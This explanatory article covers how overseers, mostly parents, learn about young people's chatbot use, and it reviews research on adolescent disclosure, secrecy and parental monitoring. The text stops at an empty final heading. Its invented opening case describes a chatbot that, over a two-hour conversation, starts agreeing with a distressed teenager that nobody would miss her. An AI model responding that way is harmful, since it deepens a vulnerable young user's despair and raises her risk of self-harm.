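# Human oversight of AI use that depends on what users choose to disclose

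## What does it mean for oversight of AI use to depend on disclosure?

Oversight of AI use means taking responsibility for preventing, noticing and dealing with harm from another person's use of systems such as chatbots. Whoever has this responsibility is the *overseer*. For a child, this is usually a parent. Schools, employers and the AI companies that run the services can also be overseers. Oversight depends on disclosure to the extent that the overseer will not find out about a harmful exchange, or will not understand it, unless the user says something.

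In an invented case, Nora, who is 15, writes to a chatbot one night that her friends have dropped her from their group chat. Over the two-hour conversation, the replies are comforting at first but later start agreeing with her that nobody would miss her. She puts the phone down frightened and cannot sleep.

Nora's father could learn of this in three ways. The company that runs the chatbot might detect signs of danger and, if his account is linked to hers, automatically send him a safety notification. He might see at breakfast that she looks terrible, and ask. Or Nora might tell him unprompted, that morning or a month later. The notification can only cover what the company's software detects, while Nora can also tell him things that no server has recorded, such as whether she believed what she read. Even if he gets a notification, he still has to talk to her.

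### The terms

*Disclosure* is telling an overseer about one's activities or experiences. It is voluntary when nobody has demanded or forced it. If Nora's father keeps her phone until she explains herself, her explanation is disclosure, but it isn't voluntary. The line between the two is blurry in practice. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, describe how researchers came to add in-between forms, such as telling part of the story or telling only if asked. They also note that only one item on a widely used questionnaire about "voluntary" disclosure asks about willingness.

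*Solicitation* is asking for information, as when Nora's father questions her at breakfast or rings the mother of one of her friends. *Monitoring rules* require a young person to report plans and whereabouts; the nearest equivalent here would be a rule that Nora must say which apps she is using. *Surveillance* is observing activity or records without relying on the person to report anything, as when Nora's father opens her phone and reads the log. With an automatic alert, the company observes the activity and he receives only the result. *Monitoring* covers all of these efforts to find out. Any of them may strike Nora as a *privacy invasion*, the sense that an overseer has entered a part of her life she considers private.

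*Secrecy* is deliberately keeping information from an overseer, and it is easy to mistake for low disclosure. *What parents don't know and how it may affect their children* (Frijns, Keijsers and colleagues, 2010) describes a teenager who chats happily about the school day while steering the conversation away from an F in chemistry. That teenager is disclosing and keeping a secret at once. Another might leave out the F only because there was more exciting news, which takes no effort and isn't meant to hide anything. If Nora forgets to mention Tuesday because she felt fine by Thursday, that is non-disclosure. Deleting the chat and saying she slept badly because of the heat would be secrecy, and the remark about the heat would also be a lie.

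Frijns and colleagues followed 309 Dutch adolescents over four annual surveys, asking three questions about telling their parents things (for instance, whether they spontaneously talk about their friends) and two about hiding things (for instance, whether they keep a lot of secrets about their free time). Two underlying factors fitted the answers much better than one, and the correlation between them was only −0.38, which suggests that secrecy is more than the absence of disclosure. So a parent cannot infer that a child who tells them a lot is hiding little.

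*Parental knowledge* is what parents know about a child's activities, friends and whereabouts, however they learned it. It is an outcome, whereas monitoring is something parents do, but researchers have often measured knowledge and called it monitoring. For example, in 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reported that about 86% of teenagers felt closely monitored. Smetana, Campione-Barr and Tilton-Weaver (2024), in *Parenting*, point out that the survey had asked how often parents *know* where the teenager is going and with whom. By that measure, a girl who tells her father everything would count as closely monitored even if he never asks.

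### Why AI use is hard to observe

People usually talk to chatbots alone and silently, on a personal device, so a parent may not know that there is anything to look for. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of US teenagers say they use chatbots, while 51% of parents think their teen does.

Parents can see some kinds of AI use more easily than others. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parenting forums. All the posts concerned young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots used for company, emotional support, role-play or romance. They argue that parents notice this use either because it leaves a trace outside the chat, such as hours of typing after midnight, or because the log contains something conspicuous, such as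 explicit messages. Venting about a fight with a friend does neither. The posts fit this pattern. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, compared with 6% of teenagers' posts. Teenagers described emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, compared with 5% of parents' posts.

Posts measure what people write about, though, which is not quite the same as what they can see. Parents go to these forums when something has gone wrong, as Berkane and colleagues acknowledge. A mother who knows that her son talks to ChatGPT about his friends, and doesn't mind, has little reason to post. The parenting sample is also small, and many of its posts are about young children. Still, parents mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did (22% of posts against 20%), but dedicated companion apps only half as often (24% against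 49%). That difference seems easier to explain by what parents can see than by who chooses to post, since a parent who came to complain about a companion app would presumably name it if they knew its name.

The number of services makes oversight harder. The posts named fourteen platforms, and a parent who has adjusted the settings on one has learned nothing about the other thirteen, or about the same service on a friend's laptop. Users can also delete records, and one parent in the sample reviewed her daughter's chats knowing that the girl was deleting some.

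Even if Nora's father gets the full log, he still has to interpret it. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 conversation logs from 11 young people who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some logs took up to 40 minutes to read, so the researchers showed interviewees excerpts. In the main study, the eight parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation as high risk, while the 13 experts in developmental psychology tended to ask whether the behavior came up again and whether it was getting worse.

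Neither habit is obviously wrong, but both require context that the user often has and a fragment of the conversation doesn't provide. For example, an alarming line may come from a story the teenager is writing with the chatbot, and two hours of bland sympathy may be the fortieth such evening in a row.

### Three things an overseer may want

Nora's father might want to prevent the exchange, to know that it happened, or to help her afterwards. Arguments about monitoring tend not to distinguish these goals, and a method that serves one can undermine another.

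Blocking the app helps with prevention, at least on that app. But if he blocks it because Nora told him about Tuesday, she has learned that telling him can lead to losing the app, and she may not tell him next time. Reading her chats every night could keep him informed for a while, but it could also make her unwilling to talk to him. A helpline number that appears on Nora's screen may help her, but he would learn nothing from it.

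One expert interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another expected automatic alerts to damage trust. These are predictions; the study did not measure how alerts affect families. Many of the parents wanted to know more, and sooner. One wanted an immediate text message if her child wrote something suicidal, and it is hard to argue that trust should come first in that case. The experts mostly agreed with her, but they disagreed with parents about which less serious matters should trigger an alert, such as sex, drugs, bullying or an unpleasant fictional character. Both groups wanted alerts to include context and advice on starting a conversation, and neither wanted a raw transcript. A system designed only to inform parents would not give them that advice.

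Achieving one aim also does not guarantee achieving the next. From the 1960s to the 1990s, public service announcements in the United States asked parents whether they knew where their children were at 10 p.m. Smetana and colleagues object that the campaign was based on the assumptions that parents who try to find out will succeed and that parents who know can keep a child out of trouble. The campaign also did not tell parents what to do with what they learned.

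### What research on families can and cannot lend

Research on what adolescents tell their parents is much older than research on children's use of chatbots. In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) reinterpreted parental knowledge as largely the product of what adolescents choose to tell. Researchers have since learned to measure telling, hiding, asking and rule-setting separately, and anyone studying oversight of AI use needs to do the same. The situations are also similar because in both, a young person decides how much to tell an overseer who has authority and usually real concern, but who was not present.

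Young people's reasons for telling their parents things, or not telling them, carry over fairly well. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that American adolescents withheld information to avoid punishment, to escape unwanted control, or because the matter seemed too trivial to mention. They told their parents things when they thought the subject was their parents' business, or when they wanted support to be available. Nora might well have weighed each of these reasons on Wednesday morning.

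The subject matter carries over less well. Most of the studies predate chatbots, and they concern whereabouts, friends and delinquency. In a typical one, *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019) asked 1,515 Swedish adolescents, starting when they were about 13, whether they want to tell their parents about an evening out, how often their parents start a conversation about the school day, and whether they need permission to stay out late on a weeknight. The outcomes included stealing from a shop, threatening someone for money, and beating or kicking someone at or near school. Nora has broken no law and possibly no rule. She would have to disclose how she felt. In *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships*, Finkenauer, Frijns and Akkus (2024) distinguish such intimate self-disclosure from routine disclosure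 of the details of the day, and a teenager may be open with one but guarded with the other.

A chat can also leave a complete written record, unlike a party, so surveillance could in principle recover far more of it than of an evening out. But teenagers can also take their problems to the chatbot itself. One teenager quoted by Berkane and colleagues reported telling ChatGPT everything while telling parents and friends nothing. The older studies had no reason to cover a confidant available on a phone at 3 a.m.

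An employee who has acted on a chatbot's bad advice, or pasted a customer's records into a chatbot, has to decide whether to tell a manager who can dismiss her, and a student faces a similar decision with a teacher who can fail him. Like Nora, both have to consider what will happen to them if they tell. But managers and teachers are not parents, so findings about families only suggest hypotheses about workplaces and schools.

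### Between-family and within-family results

Suppose a study finds that parents who check their children's phones more have children who keep more secrets. This is a *between-family* result, which compares different families with one another, so it may not mean that a child will hide less if their parents check less. *Within-family* results, which follow changes in the same family over time, can have the opposite sign.

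Here are three invented families, each observed in two months.

| Family | Month | Phone checks | Secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | 1 | 4 |
| A | April | 3 | 2 |
| B | March | 5 | 8 |
| B | April | 7 | 6 |
| C | March | 9 | 12 |
| C | April | 11 | 10 |

The between-family comparison uses each family's average. Family A averages 2 checks and 3 secrets, B averages 6 and 7, and C averages 10 and 11, so families that check more have more secrets. The within-family comparison subtracts those averages from each month's figures. In March each family was one check below its own average and one secret above it, and in April the reverse, so every family had fewer secrets in the month with more checking. An analyst who ignored the families and pooled all six rows would find a correlation of +0.83 and miss the negative relationship within families.

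Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real families. Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times at three-month intervals for *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*. Between families, adolescents who generally felt more intruded upon were also more secretive, with a strong correlation of 0.65. Within families, the association was negative, and when adolescents became more secretive than usual, they reported less intrusion three months later. Perhaps their parents had backed off or had less to notice. A conventional analysis of the same answers, which mixes the two kinds of variation, had produced small positive effects in both directions.

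The within-family result is the relevant one for a father deciding whether to read his daughter's chats, because he wants to know what tends to happen in a home like his when checking increases. It does not prove cause. In the invented table, something else could have changed in April, such as the end of exams, that made the parents more watchful and the children more open. But following the same family over time controls for its stable characteristics, including a long history of distrust that might produce both the checking and the secrets. Such studies are still scarce. *Bidirectional Models and Transactional Approaches to Parental Monitoring* (2024), a review chapter on how parents and adolescents influence each other, draws on six with yearly intervals and a handful that used daily diaries.

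## How do parents come to know what their adolescents do?

In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists who studied delinquency mostly assumed that parents could prevent it by keeping track of their children. A mother who finds out that her son spends his evenings with boys who shoplift, for example, can punish him or keep him away from them. The data seemed to support this assumption, because adolescents with high "monitoring" scores got into less trouble. Psychologists built prevention programs on the idea, and the World Health Organization included monitoring questions in its assessments of child development. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recall television advertisements in which parents said that their kid didn't smoke and that they knew because they asked.

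Researchers usually arrived at those scores by asking adolescents how much their parents "really know" about where they go and what they do, which doesn't reveal how the parents found out. Two mothers might both know that their sons spent Saturday night at a party with beer, one because she phoned the other parents, and the other because her son wanted to talk on Sunday about a girl he had met there. Both mothers would get top scores for monitoring, although the second only listened. If boys who talk to their mothers also tend to stay out of trouble, for whatever reason, researchers who use this score will conclude that monitoring works.

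Most of these studies also surveyed each family only once, so they could not show whether parents' knowledge came before or after the good behavior.

### Separating knowing from finding out

In 2000, Stattin and Kerr published two papers that measured the possible sources of parents' knowledge separately. The first covered 703 adolescents aged 14 in central Sweden and their parents. The second, *What parents know, how they know it, and several forms of adolescent adjustment*, covered 1,186 adolescents of the same age. Stattin and Kerr asked about knowledge much as earlier researchers had, but added scales for disclosure, solicitation and monitoring rules.

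The examples below come from *Evidence of Factorial Validity of Parental Knowledge, Control and Solicitation* (Lionetti, Keijsers and colleagues, 2016), in which 1,071 Italian adolescents aged 13 to 18 completed the four scales. Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

| Scale | Items | What some of the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | 9 | Whether parents know what the adolescent spends money on, or when an exam is coming up |
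| Adolescent disclosure | 5 | Whether the adolescent talks about friends without prompting, or keeps a lot of secrets about free time (scored in reverse) |
| Parental solicitation | 5 | How often parents ask about the school day, or talk with friends who come to the house |
| Parental control (monitoring rules) | 6 | Whether the adolescent needs permission to go out on a weeknight, or has to explain a late return |

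These scales let researchers compare how well disclosure, solicitation and rules explain what parents know. They usually use multiple regression, which can estimate, for example, how much parents' knowledge differs between adolescents who disclose more and those who disclose less, when their parents ask equally often and have equally many rules. In the first paper, parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. This was true for girls and boys, whether adolescents or parents filled in the questionnaire, and whether or not the adolescent had behavior problems.

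Stattin and Kerr then looked at delinquency, measured broadly as norm-breaking and narrowly as contact with the police. Disclosure again had the closest link. Kiesner (2009) describes a demanding version of the comparison, a regression that also included solicitation, control, how much the adolescent hung out, and three interaction terms that let a predictor's effect vary with the amount of hanging out. Disclosure was the only predictor reliably related to norm-breaking. Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance were not the best prescription for parents, and that researchers should find out what makes children tell.

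### Feeling controlled

In the second paper, Kerr and Stattin also asked the 14-year-olds whether they felt controlled. Those who did were worse adjusted, and parents' rules were linked to good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for this feeling statistically.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a curfew directly prevents two offenses a year but also makes a boy feel controlled, and boys who feel controlled commit two more. Overall, the curfew appears to do nothing, but an analyst who compares only boys who feel equally controlled will find the two prevented offenses.

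Later Swedish studies are consistent with these findings. Kapetanovic, Bohlin and colleagues (2017), in *Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge, feelings of being overly controlled*, studied 1,520 young adolescents. Those with more rules used fewer substances, while those who felt overly controlled engaged in more risk behavior. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall summarize a study that followed Swedish adolescents over time. In that study, rules predicted later declines in both norm-breaking and self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring predicted a growing sense of being overcontrolled, which in turn predicted more norm-breaking and more depressive symptoms.

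The causal explanation is less certain than the calculations suggest, because some adolescents may feel controlled as a result of what they were already doing. A boy who wants to be out drinking, for example, will find a ten o'clock curfew more oppressive than a boy who would rather stay in. Still, these results make it hard to treat the weak overall link between rules and behavior as proof that rules have no effect.

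### How good is the evidence about knowledge?

The claim that parents know mainly what their children tell them has held up well. Kerr, Stattin and Burk replicated and extended the finding in 2010 with data that followed families over time. American researchers repeated the comparison in a more ethnically diverse sample, and parents' knowledge was again more strongly related to disclosure than to solicitation. In the Italian study, Lionetti and colleagues found that disclosure contributed most to parents' knowledge, rules and low secrecy contributed less, and solicitation had no significant link with it. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe similar findings from Chile, the Philippines and the United States, and note that some Chilean adolescents tell their parents almost everything even though nobody actively monitors them.

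Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) think the field went too far in playing down monitoring, but in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* they agree that most of what parents know comes from disclosure. They object that monitoring might change behavior without informing parents of anything, for instance because an adolescent knows that a parent could check.

But the scales probably make disclosure look stronger than it is, because some of the knowledge and disclosure items are almost the same question. In the Italian version, one knowledge item is about whether parents know how the adolescent is doing in different school subjects, and one disclosure item is about whether the adolescent wants to tell them about school, including how classes are going. The answers to these two items are likely to agree. The solicitation scale has less in common with the knowledge scale.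 One of its items is about when the parents last had extra time to sit down and listen, and parents can listen patiently without learning much about schoolwork.

The criticism that only one disclosure item measured willingness also matters here. In the version that Frijns and colleagues used, one question is whether adolescents *spontaneously* tell their parents about their friends, but another is whether they usually tell them how school was when they get home. A girl whose father asks about school every afternoon, and who always answers, can truthfully say "often". Her disclosure score then includes what she told him because he asked, and the regression attributes what he learned that way to her disclosure. So the scales cannot cleanly separate parents who learn by asking from those who learn without asking.

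A bigger gap is the lack of questions about surveillance. Stattin and Kerr mention it in their conclusion, but the scales for parents' efforts cover asking and rule-setting, which mostly depend on the adolescent to supply the answer. Talking to the adolescent's friends is a partial exception. None of the 25 items in the Italian version concerns reading a diary, searching a bedroom or checking a phone. The finding that parents' own efforts add little to their knowledge therefore doesn't cover reading Nora's chat log. Her father would probably learn a good deal from it, at least the first time.

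### Who is doing the reporting

Who fills in the questionnaire also matters. An adolescent who feels warmly about her mother might give high ratings both to how much she tells her mother and to how much her mother knows, which would produce a correlation even if the two were barely related.

In *Adolescent Information Management and Parental Knowledge in Non-Latino White and Latino Youth*, Tucker, Wiebe and colleagues (2018) surveyed 118 American adolescents aged 10 to 15 with type 1 diabetes, and their mothers. Managing the disease means checking blood sugar and taking insulin every day, which adolescents increasingly do by themselves. The researchers asked the adolescents how much they told their mothers about managing their diabetes, how much they hid, and how much their mothers really knew. They also asked the mothers how much they knew.

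| Correlation with mother's knowledge | Adolescent rates her knowledge | Mother rates her own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to mother | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Secrecy from mother | −0.32 | 0.03 |

When mothers report how much they know, the link between disclosure and knowledge remains, but it is only about half as strong. The link with secrecy disappears, as mothers whose children were hiding things felt just as well informed as other mothers. This makes sense, since a mother cannot easily take into account what she has never heard of. The pattern is not confined to diabetes. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* (Olsson, Kalin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study of 1,885 adolescents in southern Sweden, in which disclosure was again the strongest predictor of parents' knowledge and parents overestimated how much they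 knew. If Nora's father feels that he has a good idea of what she does online, that is poor evidence that she is hiding nothing.

Tucker and colleagues also used a method without rating scales. They asked each adolescent to describe up to two problems with their diabetes from the past week, such as low blood sugar or a forgotten check, and say whether each parent knew about it and how. Parents mostly knew because the adolescent had told them. Overlapping questionnaire items are unlikely to explain this result, because the interviewers traced particular pieces of information to a source. The result relies on the adolescents' accounts, since nobody asked the mothers how they had found out. It is still striking, because parents can often check the readings stored in a blood glucose meter.

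### Does telling parents keep adolescents out of trouble?

There is stronger evidence about how parents learn what their adolescents do than about whether disclosure itself prevents harm. Adolescents who tell their parents more get into less trouble on average, but there could be several reasons for this even if telling their parents doesn't protect them.

One explanation is that researchers were measuring secrecy rather than disclosure. The original disclosure scale counts keeping secrets as low disclosure, but Lionetti and colleagues confirmed in their Italian sample that the two are distinct. When Frijns and colleagues separated them in a four-year study, only secrecy predicted later delinquency.

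They used a *cross-lagged* model, which predicts each year's answers from the previous year's. To test whether secrecy comes before delinquency, they checked whether adolescents who kept more secrets one year committed more offenses the next year than their earlier offenses would predict. They tested the opposite direction in the same way. The numbers below are standardized coefficients. A value of 0.12 means that, other things equal, an adolescent one standard deviation above average on the first measure scores 0.12 standard deviations higher on the second a year later.

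| Path | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Year 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy to later delinquency | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Disclosure to later delinquency | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Delinquency to later secrecy | 0.18 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.11 |
| Delinquency to later disclosure | −0.01 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

These effects are small. The delinquency questionnaire listed 16 minor offenses, such as shoplifting and vandalism, each rated from "never" to "four times or more". One extra point on the five-point secrecy scale predicted an increase the next year of between about half a step and just over one step in the total across all 16 offenses. One step is the difference between never having shoplifted and having done it once.

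Frijns and colleagues suggest several reasons why secrecy might be harmful. Keeping a secret takes constant effort, which is stressful. An adolescent who hides something never hears what a parent thinks of it, and if the hiding works, he may conclude that he can get away with more. They also concede that the secrecy questions are about free time, nights and weekends, while two of the three disclosure questions are about school. Adolescents shoplift in their free time, so questions about free time have an advantage in predicting shoplifting.

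For depression, which is closer to Nora's situation, the results were less consistent. Secrecy predicted more depressive symptoms only in the first interval, when the adolescents were about 13. In that same interval, adolescents with more depressive symptoms told their parents less a year later but didn't keep more secrets. Perhaps they had withdrawn without setting out to hide anything, though this evidence comes from only one of the three intervals.

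### Having more to hide

Another explanation is that bad behavior leads adolescents to disclose less. An adolescent who starts drinking has something new to hide. If he then tells his parents less, a survey that questions him only once will find little disclosure together with bad behavior, even if his silence did nothing to cause the drinking.

*Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency* (McCann, Perra and colleagues, 2016) had enough data to examine both directions. The study followed 4,937 pupils in Northern Ireland from about age 11 to 16. Every year the pupils reported how often they drank and answered Stattin and Kerr's questions, with telling and hiding scored separately. The analysis adjusted for family affluence, mental health, living arrangements and the relationship with parents.

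Drinking clearly predicted greater secrecy a year later. Pupils who drank at least weekly scored 0.30 to 0.42 standard deviations higher on secrecy than pupils who didn't drink, after adjusting for their earlier secrecy. Their disclosure scores were only 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations lower, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. The weekly drinkers seem to have kept talking at home about as much as expected, while hiding considerably more.

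The association also held in the other direction, as pupils who were one standard deviation less secretive had 17% to 24% lower odds of drinking more frequently the next year. Disclosure had a smaller, separate association, with odds 8% to 12% lower in the first three intervals and no clear difference in the last. Frijns and colleagues found no association for disclosure after accounting for secrecy, but their sample of 309 adolescents could easily have missed an effect this small, and they studied other offenses. Disclosure seems to be weakly linked to later behavior.

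So secrecy and drinking probably increase each other, and a single survey shows only the combined result. Parents also respond to their children's behavior. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study in which parents relaxed their rules between the ages of 13 and 16 while delinquency rose and disclosure fell. Anyone who surveyed those families only at 16 would find lax parents with delinquent children, and might well conclude that the laxity caused the delinquency.

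Following families for years doesn't settle the question either, because the models in both studies mix differences between families with changes within them. Part of the apparent sequence may only reflect lasting differences between families. McCann and colleagues also questioned only the pupils, so they don't know which parents already knew about the drinking or had allowed it.

### What kind of person tells

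The same American researchers who replicated the finding about knowledge also measured the adolescents' personalities. Solicitation, knowledge and disclosure generally did not predict delinquency once the researchers took personality into account, but personality still helped to predict it after they accounted for all three.

A cautious, easygoing boy, for example, may tell his parents about his day because he likes talking to them, and stay out of fights because he dislikes fights. Getting a more reckless boy to talk more at dinner would not make him cautious or easygoing. This weakens the case that disclosure, rather than monitoring, keeps adolescents safe. It doesn't strengthen the case for monitoring, though, since the link between solicitation and delinquency mostly disappeared as well.

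Personality may explain less than it appears to. It is not fixed at 14, and years with parents who listen calmly might make a child both more open and less reckless. In that case, controlling for personality would remove part of the benefit the researchers were looking for. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to start a study earlier in childhood, or change how much adolescents tell their parents and measure the effects.

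### When telling goes together with hiding

Diabetes is a good test of whether telling parents more helps adolescents, because a parent who knows about a problem can often do something about it that evening. The outcome can also be measured without relying on anyone's opinion, using a blood test called HbA1c. It reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, and higher values mean poorer control. In the study by Tucker and colleagues, adolescents who told their parents more tended to have lower HbA1c, with correlations of −0.24 for disclosure to mothers and −0.33 for disclosure to fathers.

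These are modest correlations from a single survey, and the mechanism is unclear. Tucker and colleagues found that disclosure and secrecy were still associated with diabetes management and depressive symptoms after accounting for how much parents knew. If disclosure helped only by informing parents, those associations should have disappeared. Perhaps the knowledge scale missed what parents learned, or perhaps adolescents who look after their diabetes conscientiously are also happy to talk about it because they have nothing embarrassing to report.

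An earlier study by Osborn and colleagues (2013), summarized by Tucker and colleagues, found that disclosure was associated with better diabetes management only among adolescents who kept few secrets. Those who kept more secrets had more depressive symptoms, however much they disclosed.

Tucker and colleagues give the example of an adolescent who admits to eating something that raised her blood sugar but doesn't mention that she skipped an insulin dose. Her parents now have an explanation for the high reading, but it is wrong or, at best, incomplete. They may talk to her about snacks and think the problem is solved. Nora could similarly tell her father about the group chat and leave out the two hours with the chatbot. He would comfort her about her friends and have no particular reason to ask what she did next.

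## Does asking questions or setting rules bring more disclosure?

Parents learn most of what they know about their children from the children themselves, so they may want their children to tell them more. Nora's father could ask her more questions, or he could make a rule that she has to tell him which chatbots she uses. Either way, Nora would know what he was doing, which she wouldn't if he secretly read her phone.

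Simple correlations suggest that both asking questions and setting rules bring more disclosure. Liu, Chen and Brown (2019), in *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?*, pooled results from studies of 10- to 18-year-olds. Adolescents whose parents asked more questions also disclosed more, with an average correlation of 0.44. The average correlation between disclosure and behavioral control, which includes setting and enforcing rules, was 0.36.

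But most of the reviewed studies surveyed families only once, so a correlation between parents' questions and children's disclosure could also mean that disclosure leads to questions. A girl who mentions at dinner that two of her friends have fallen out gives her father something to ask about the next day. If she answers "fine" to everything, he may eventually stop asking.

### Changes within the same family

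Kapetanovic and colleagues could test both directions because they gave 1,515 Swedish adolescents the same questionnaire three times between ages 13 and almost 16. Their model isolates changes within families, so they could test, for example, whether a boy whose parents ask more than usual when he is 13 tells them more than usual at 14. Changes within families made up about half of the variation in disclosure, and lasting differences between families made up the rest.

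When parents asked one standard deviation more than usual, adolescents disclosed about 0.17 standard deviations more than usual the following year. The effect of disclosure on later asking was slightly weaker, at about 0.12. So asking and telling seem to reinforce each other. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that adolescents may take questions as a sign of care, and that parents may lose interest in asking if they hear little back. If so, both can also decline together, with parents asking fewer questions and adolescents disclosing less each year.

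Stricter rules, however, predicted no change in disclosure (0.01). This may be because one of the disclosure questions is whether a girl wants to tell her parents about her evening when she gets home, and a rule can make her say where she is going without making her want to talk. Parents who asked more than usual also tended to relax their rules a year later, perhaps because they felt better informed.

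The rules may still have done some good, since stricter rules predicted slightly less delinquency a year later (−0.06). Asking had no direct link with later delinquency. When adolescents disclosed more than usual, this predicted less delinquency (about −0.17). That is better evidence that telling parents things protects adolescents than results from studies that mix differences between families with changes within them. But an earlier Dutch study with about a fifth as many adolescents found no such effect within families, possibly because it was too small to detect one.

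All the data came from the adolescents, so a girl who is getting on better with her mother may simply notice more of her mother's questions. An event such as a divorce could also change both how much parents ask and how much their children tell them.

### A different result from eight countries

Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, surveyed 1,215 adolescents in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States at about ages 13, 15 and 16. At each age, those whose parents asked more also disclosed more, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.47, almost exactly the average that Liu and colleagues found.

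However, how much parents asked when their children were 13 did not predict disclosure at 15, and asking at 15 did not predict disclosure at 16, once the analysis accounted for earlier disclosure, rules, manipulative parenting, and how warm, neglectful or overcontrolling the parents seemed. Rules did not predict later disclosure either.

The evidence gives little support to the choice of countries as an explanation, even though Swedish families place unusual weight on open discussion. Selçuk and colleagues compared the three more individualistic countries in their sample with the five more collectivistic ones and found no reliable difference in how parents' behavior related to disclosure. The comparison was crude, with only about 100 to 130 adolescents from most of the countries. Still, Kerr, Stattin and Burk had also followed Swedish adolescents and did not find that asking predicted later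 disclosure.

The interval between surveys could matter too. If Nora's father asks on Tuesday how she is, any effect may show up that evening and be gone before a researcher returns two years later. Selçuk and colleagues point to a diary study and a study with weekly questionnaires in which adolescents disclosed more when their parents asked more. But the interval can't explain much of the disagreement with Kapetanovic and colleagues, because Selçuk and colleagues' second interval was also about a year, and asking didn't predict disclosure there either.

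Their longer list of controls is a more plausible explanation. If questions work by making adolescents feel that their parents care, comparing only adolescents who feel equally cared for removes part of the effect. The results give this some support, because adolescents whose parents asked more at 13 saw them as warmer at 15. But warmth at 15 did not predict disclosure at 16, so the explanation is incomplete.

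The result also depended on how disclosure was measured. Two of the five disclosure questions were about hiding things. When Selçuk and colleagues removed those two and kept all the controls, asking did predict later disclosure, with coefficients of 0.11 over the first interval and 0.09 over the second. Perhaps questions get adolescents to say more but not to hide less, and a score that combines the two would obscure the effect. But Kapetanovic and colleagues found an effect using five questions from Stattin and Kerr's scale, which originally included the two about hiding things.

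Selçuk and colleagues used a statistical model that did not separate changes within families from differences between them, and they acknowledge that this could explain some conflicting findings. Kapetanovic and colleagues analyzed their own data with both this kind of model and one that isolated changes within families. Stricter rules were followed by more asking in the first model, but more asking was followed by looser rules in the second.

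Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the disagreement, but it is smaller than it sounds. The coefficients were 0.17 in one study and about 0.10 in the other (without the secrecy questions), and both suggest that asking has a small positive effect. Neither study found that open questions or rules made adolescents disclose less later.

### Who is asking, and how

Averages like these include very different parents. Researchers have studied one difference, *autonomy support*, which means helping a young person act for reasons she can accept as her own. Parents do this by offering choices within limits, explaining their demands, and taking objections seriously. For example, Nora's father might still set a rule that phones stay out of the bedrooms at night, but explain that he is doing so because she has been exhausted, listen to her complaints, and let her decide where the phone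 charges.

*Psychological control* means using guilt or withdrawing affection to change what a child thinks, feels or does. Nora's father would be using it if he told her that she had hurt him by confiding in a machine, and then barely spoke to her until she apologized.

In *Parental Solicitation and Adolescents' Information Management*, Baudat, Van Petegem and colleagues (2019) surveyed 351 Swiss adolescents, aged 15 on average, about each parent separately. They combined autonomy support and controlling parenting into one scale. Parents scored low if they threatened their children with punishment, made them feel guilty, or seemed proud of them only when they were the best.

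Adolescents whose parents asked more questions also disclosed more, and the link was about equally strong however controlling the parents were. The researchers had expected questions from autonomy-supportive parents to bring more disclosure than questions from controlling ones. Parenting style did matter for lying and for keeping secrets from fathers. The table gives standardized coefficients for the link between asking and each of these outcomes.

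| Link between a parent's asking and... | Low autonomy support | High autonomy support |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to father | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| Lies to mother | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.26 |
| Secrets from father | −0.36 | −0.06 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Among controlling fathers, asking more questions was associated with fewer secrets but more lies from their adolescents. Baudat and colleagues sensibly suggest that an adolescent can keep quiet around a controlling father who asks nothing, but once he asks, she has to say something, and it may not be true. If Nora expects trouble, her father's question at breakfast could prompt the story about the heat. If he judged his questions only by how much she told him, he would think they were working even when she was lying.

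The abstract reports the finding about more lies for mothers as well as fathers, but the detailed results show it only for fathers. Because this was a single survey, the lying may have come first. A father who has caught his son lying has good reason to ask more questions, and the son may well describe him as controlling.

The scales for asking and disclosure are also hard to tell apart. Adolescents' answers about how much their fathers asked and how much they told their fathers were so similar that the scales failed a standard test of whether they measure different things. Baudat and colleagues had to drop one of the disclosure questions. The overlap is understandable because one of the questions about asking is how often parents start a conversation about the school day, and a conversation also depends on the adolescent talking. This overlap is another reason to be cautious about the large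 correlations in one-time surveys.

Selçuk and colleagues found that adolescents who reported more psychological control at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15, and that those who felt more overcontrolled at 15 disclosed less at 16. They conclude that parents are most likely to encourage disclosure by avoiding psychological control. Parents have plenty of other reasons to avoid it, but this one is weak. The combined effect across both steps was −0.01, so an adolescent who reported one standard deviation more psychological control at 13 would disclose only a hundredth of a standard deviation less at 16.

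### Whose business is it?

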